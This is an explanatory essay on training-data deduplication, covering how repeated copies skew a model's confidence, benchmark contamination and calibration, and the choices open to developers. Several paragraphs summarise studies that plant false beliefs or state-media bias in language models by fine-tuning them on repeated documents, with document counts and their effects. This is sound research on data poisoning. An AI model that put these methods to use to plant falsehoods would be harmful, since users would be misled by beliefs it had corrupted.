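Repetition is evidence of truth only if the sources are independent. Suppose a name has two possible spellings, equally likely at the outset, and any writer who checks gets it right 90% of the time. Each independent statement multiplies the odds in favor of its spelling by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so k statements that agree give odds of

$$9^{k} : 1$$

Six independent writers who agree give odds of more than 500,000 to 1. The wire story's 40 copies give only 9 to 1 if the other outlets reprinted the reporter's spelling without checking it. Counting them as 40 independent sources would give about 10³⁸ to 1. The six pages about the botanist are also weaker evidence than they seem if all the writers relied on one parish register.

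Next-token training doesn't make this calculation, but it does treat each copy as a separate example. If all 40 copies of the wire story misspell a name and six independent pages spell it correctly, a model that matched those frequencies would give the wrong spelling a probability of 87%. Cutting the story to one copy would lower this to 14%. If the software also merged the six correct pages into one, the probability would rise to 50%.

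In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When a single false rule produced all the errors and the two kinds of solution were equally common, the models showed no preference for the correct one. When 60% of the solutions were false, the models favored the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, they favored it in 90% of pairs.

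Random errors did less damage than consistent ones. With one random error for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, while matching the frequencies would have given it 50%. This matters for deduplication because independent writers tend to make different mistakes, while copies repeat the same one. The advantage was modest, though, and didn't appear at every model size. One false rule of a different design also lost some probability to the correct answer, so consistency alone may not explain the result.

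Much larger models also learn false claims from repeated training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 40,000 machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. The model typically began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. It usually kept giving that answer when told that its training had included something false, except for the least plausible claims.

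They also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the amount of training fixed. Far fewer documents, repeated many times, taught the model plausible falsehoods about as well as 40,000 different ones. For one blatant falsehood, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents twenty times each. In another test, more varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to use the false claim in related tasks. These results don't show what 40 copies of one wire story would do, because even the 2,000 documents were far more varied than that.

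In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of one source appearing many times. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long word sequences shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites.

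Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers. Unscripted state media on the same topics had a smaller effect. The experiment didn't measure the model's confidence in any false claim, only favorability, and the researchers didn't test whether deduplication would reduce the effect.

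### Repetition inside a prompt

Experiments with prompts can separate repetition from agreement more cleanly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person or thing. One table came from a government office and the other from a social media account. The models generally favored the government's version. These changes moved their answers toward the social media version by the following averages:

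| Change to the prompt | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A second account posts the same table | 33.9 points |
| The same account posts its table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts are named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Repeating one witness therefore had almost the same effect as adding another. Naming a second witness without repeating the text had little effect.

People are also more likely to accept a statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a medium-sized effect. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) repeated claims to language models in a simulated news feed. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated claims as more truthful, while GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. Repetition in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so neither study is direct evidence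 about copies in training data.

### Should copies count as corroboration?

Copies repeat a claim without adding independent evidence for it, so the argument for deduplication is that it should bring the frequencies in the corpus, and the confidence a model learns from them, closer to the actual evidence. Krestnikov's results support this for consistent errors. But if most copied news is correct, removing copies could leave a model underconfident about true claims. Nobody appears to have compared ECE in models trained on original and deduplicated versions of the same corpus.

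The number of copies of a page can also be informative. An editor who reprints a story may have judged it reliable, and Fang and colleagues found that heavily duplicated pages in an already filtered corpus made good training text. This is a reason to record the number of copies, but not to keep them all in the corpus. Forty editors reprinting a story because they trust the same agency still provide much less evidence for it than 40 reporters working independently.

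The objection that deduplication destroys real corroboration applies most strongly to software that compares meaning. If it merges the botanist's six pages, the corpus no longer shows that six writers agreed, and the one remaining page may contain the typo. Software that looks for long identical passages would keep all six. It could still remove some corroboration if, for example, two museums checked a date separately and published it in the same standard template.

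A model may have other clues about which text is reliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that false statements cluster, so one false statement on a page makes others there more likely. In annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance predicts. However, such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are weak evidence that errors cluster. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing their documents to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made little difference to what the model learned.

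### Losing the credit line

As Lee and colleagues warned, deleting repeated strings could remove a credit and leave the text it belonged to. Long credits are most at risk. A three-word byline is too short for a 50-token rule to catch, but a standard paragraph naming an agency, its editors and its licence could be long enough. The software would keep that paragraph on one page and cut it from all the others, including pages whose articles appear nowhere else.

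Removing whole documents can also delete the only copy that names the source. If only one of the wire story's 40 pages names the agency and the software keeps a page at random, the credit has a 1 in 40 chance of surviving. Keeping the page with the fullest credit would avoid this. Copying often removes the credit before any deduplication, judging by the 12% figure for Chinese state media.

It is unclear how much losing a source's credit affects a model. Slocum and colleagues' result suggests that a missing credit may hardly change what a model treats as true. But when Schuster and colleagues named sources in the prompt, the names did affect the models' output. Without a credit, a model is also less likely to learn to tell users where a claim came from, or that a claim that appears on many pages came from one agency.

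### When test questions are in the training data

A model looks more accurate than it is when its test data has copies in its training data. Lee and colleagues found near-copies in the training data for 4.6% of validation pages in C4 and 14.4% in RealNews. A model trained on LM1B had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data, and 23.6 on the rest.

Copies of test questions in the training data can also make a model seem better calibrated than it is. For example, a model that is 70% confident on new questions but gets only 40% right would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 30 points. If 30 of 100 test questions were in its training data and it answered those correctly with full confidence, its measured accuracy would rise to 58% and its ECE would fall to 21 points. A developer who used that test to set a confidence threshold for abstention would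 let the model guess too often.

Removing exact copies of test questions isn't enough to prevent contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test problems. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They embedded all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and had Google's Gemini models judge the closest matches.

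The search found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best existing filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data for reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

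Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. They made the duplicates in several ways. The benchmarks included MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
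| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Training on duplicates of some MuSR questions improved answers to the remaining questions just as much, while scores on a related test stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The flat scores are weak evidence for it, because Olmo 3 was already scoring near chance on the related test. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised scores on a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what the model learned there was more general.

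A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates, with four semantic duplicates of each seen MuSR question among 10,000 training examples. After ten epochs, all three models tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the questions than they did after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the model getting worse when trained without duplicates. The number of duplicates per question was based on the rate found for MBPP, but the 500 duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. That share may be higher than in a real corpus, where one training problem can duplicate several test problems.

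The study didn't measure confidence. But if duplicates raise accuracy on a benchmark's unseen questions, holding out some of those questions won't give a reliable estimate of calibration outside that benchmark.

Tests of factual recall need a different rule from tests of reasoning. A reworded version of a logic puzzle in the training data can spoil the puzzle as a test, but a model is supposed to learn the botanist's birth date from the six independent pages that state it. A developer should remove the copied quiz question and keep those pages.

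### Choices for a developer

A developer has to decide what to remove, what to record, what to repeat and what to leave to later training. The evidence for these choices is uneven:

| Choice | What rests on evidence | What rests on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove surplus copies of long passages | It sharply reduced unprompted copying in models trained on C4, but not in Pythia | It makes confidence better calibrated |
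| Keep differently worded statements of a fact | Varied wording helped small models answer questions | Keeping them improves confidence or reduces fabrication |
| Keep the copy with the fullest credit | None yet | It helps a model link claims to sources |
| Record copies and independent statements separately | Frequency counts can improve confidence estimates | Counts of independent statements would work better |
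| Repeat selected facts in new wording | More exposures and questions in the training data improved recall | It reduces fabrication after pretraining on web text |
| Remove test problems, including reworded ones | Duplicates can raise scores on unseen questions | Removing them makes measured calibration more reliable |

Deduplication reduces a model's verbatim copying most for passages that have many duplicates, and it lets developers choose what to repeat, as FineWeb2's rehydration does. But weighting text by its number of copies would favor the wire story over the botanist, so developers who care about facts also need to estimate how many independent statements of each fact exist. Differences in wording, publisher and date would give a rough estimate. Any rule that repeats rare facts needs to exclude private details first.

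Recorded counts can be useful even if developers don't use them to change the training mix. When Ni and colleagues used popularity counts from Wikidata and Wikipedia to adjust their models' confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Counting statements in the actual training corpus might work better, but their study didn't test this.

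Deduplication can't teach a model to decline to answer, so developers have to do that in later training. Counts of how often facts appear in the training data could help them find facts the model probably hasn't learned, but they would still need to check its answers, because a small model may fail to recall a fact that a large one knows. *I-CALM* (2026) tested two OpenAI models under several schemes for rewarding answers and abstentions. Both were less reliable and less well calibrated on rare facts, but the same incentive can affect two models differently. On rare facts, GPT-5 mini mainly answered fewer questions, while GPT-4o mini separated its errors from its correct answers better than it did on common facts.

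Calibration and honesty also depend on which tests developers optimize for. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't be enough while most major benchmarks reward guessing. A developer could deduplicate carefully, keep every independent statement and record accurate counts, and still undo much of the benefit by choosing the final model with a test that marks "I don't know" as wrong.
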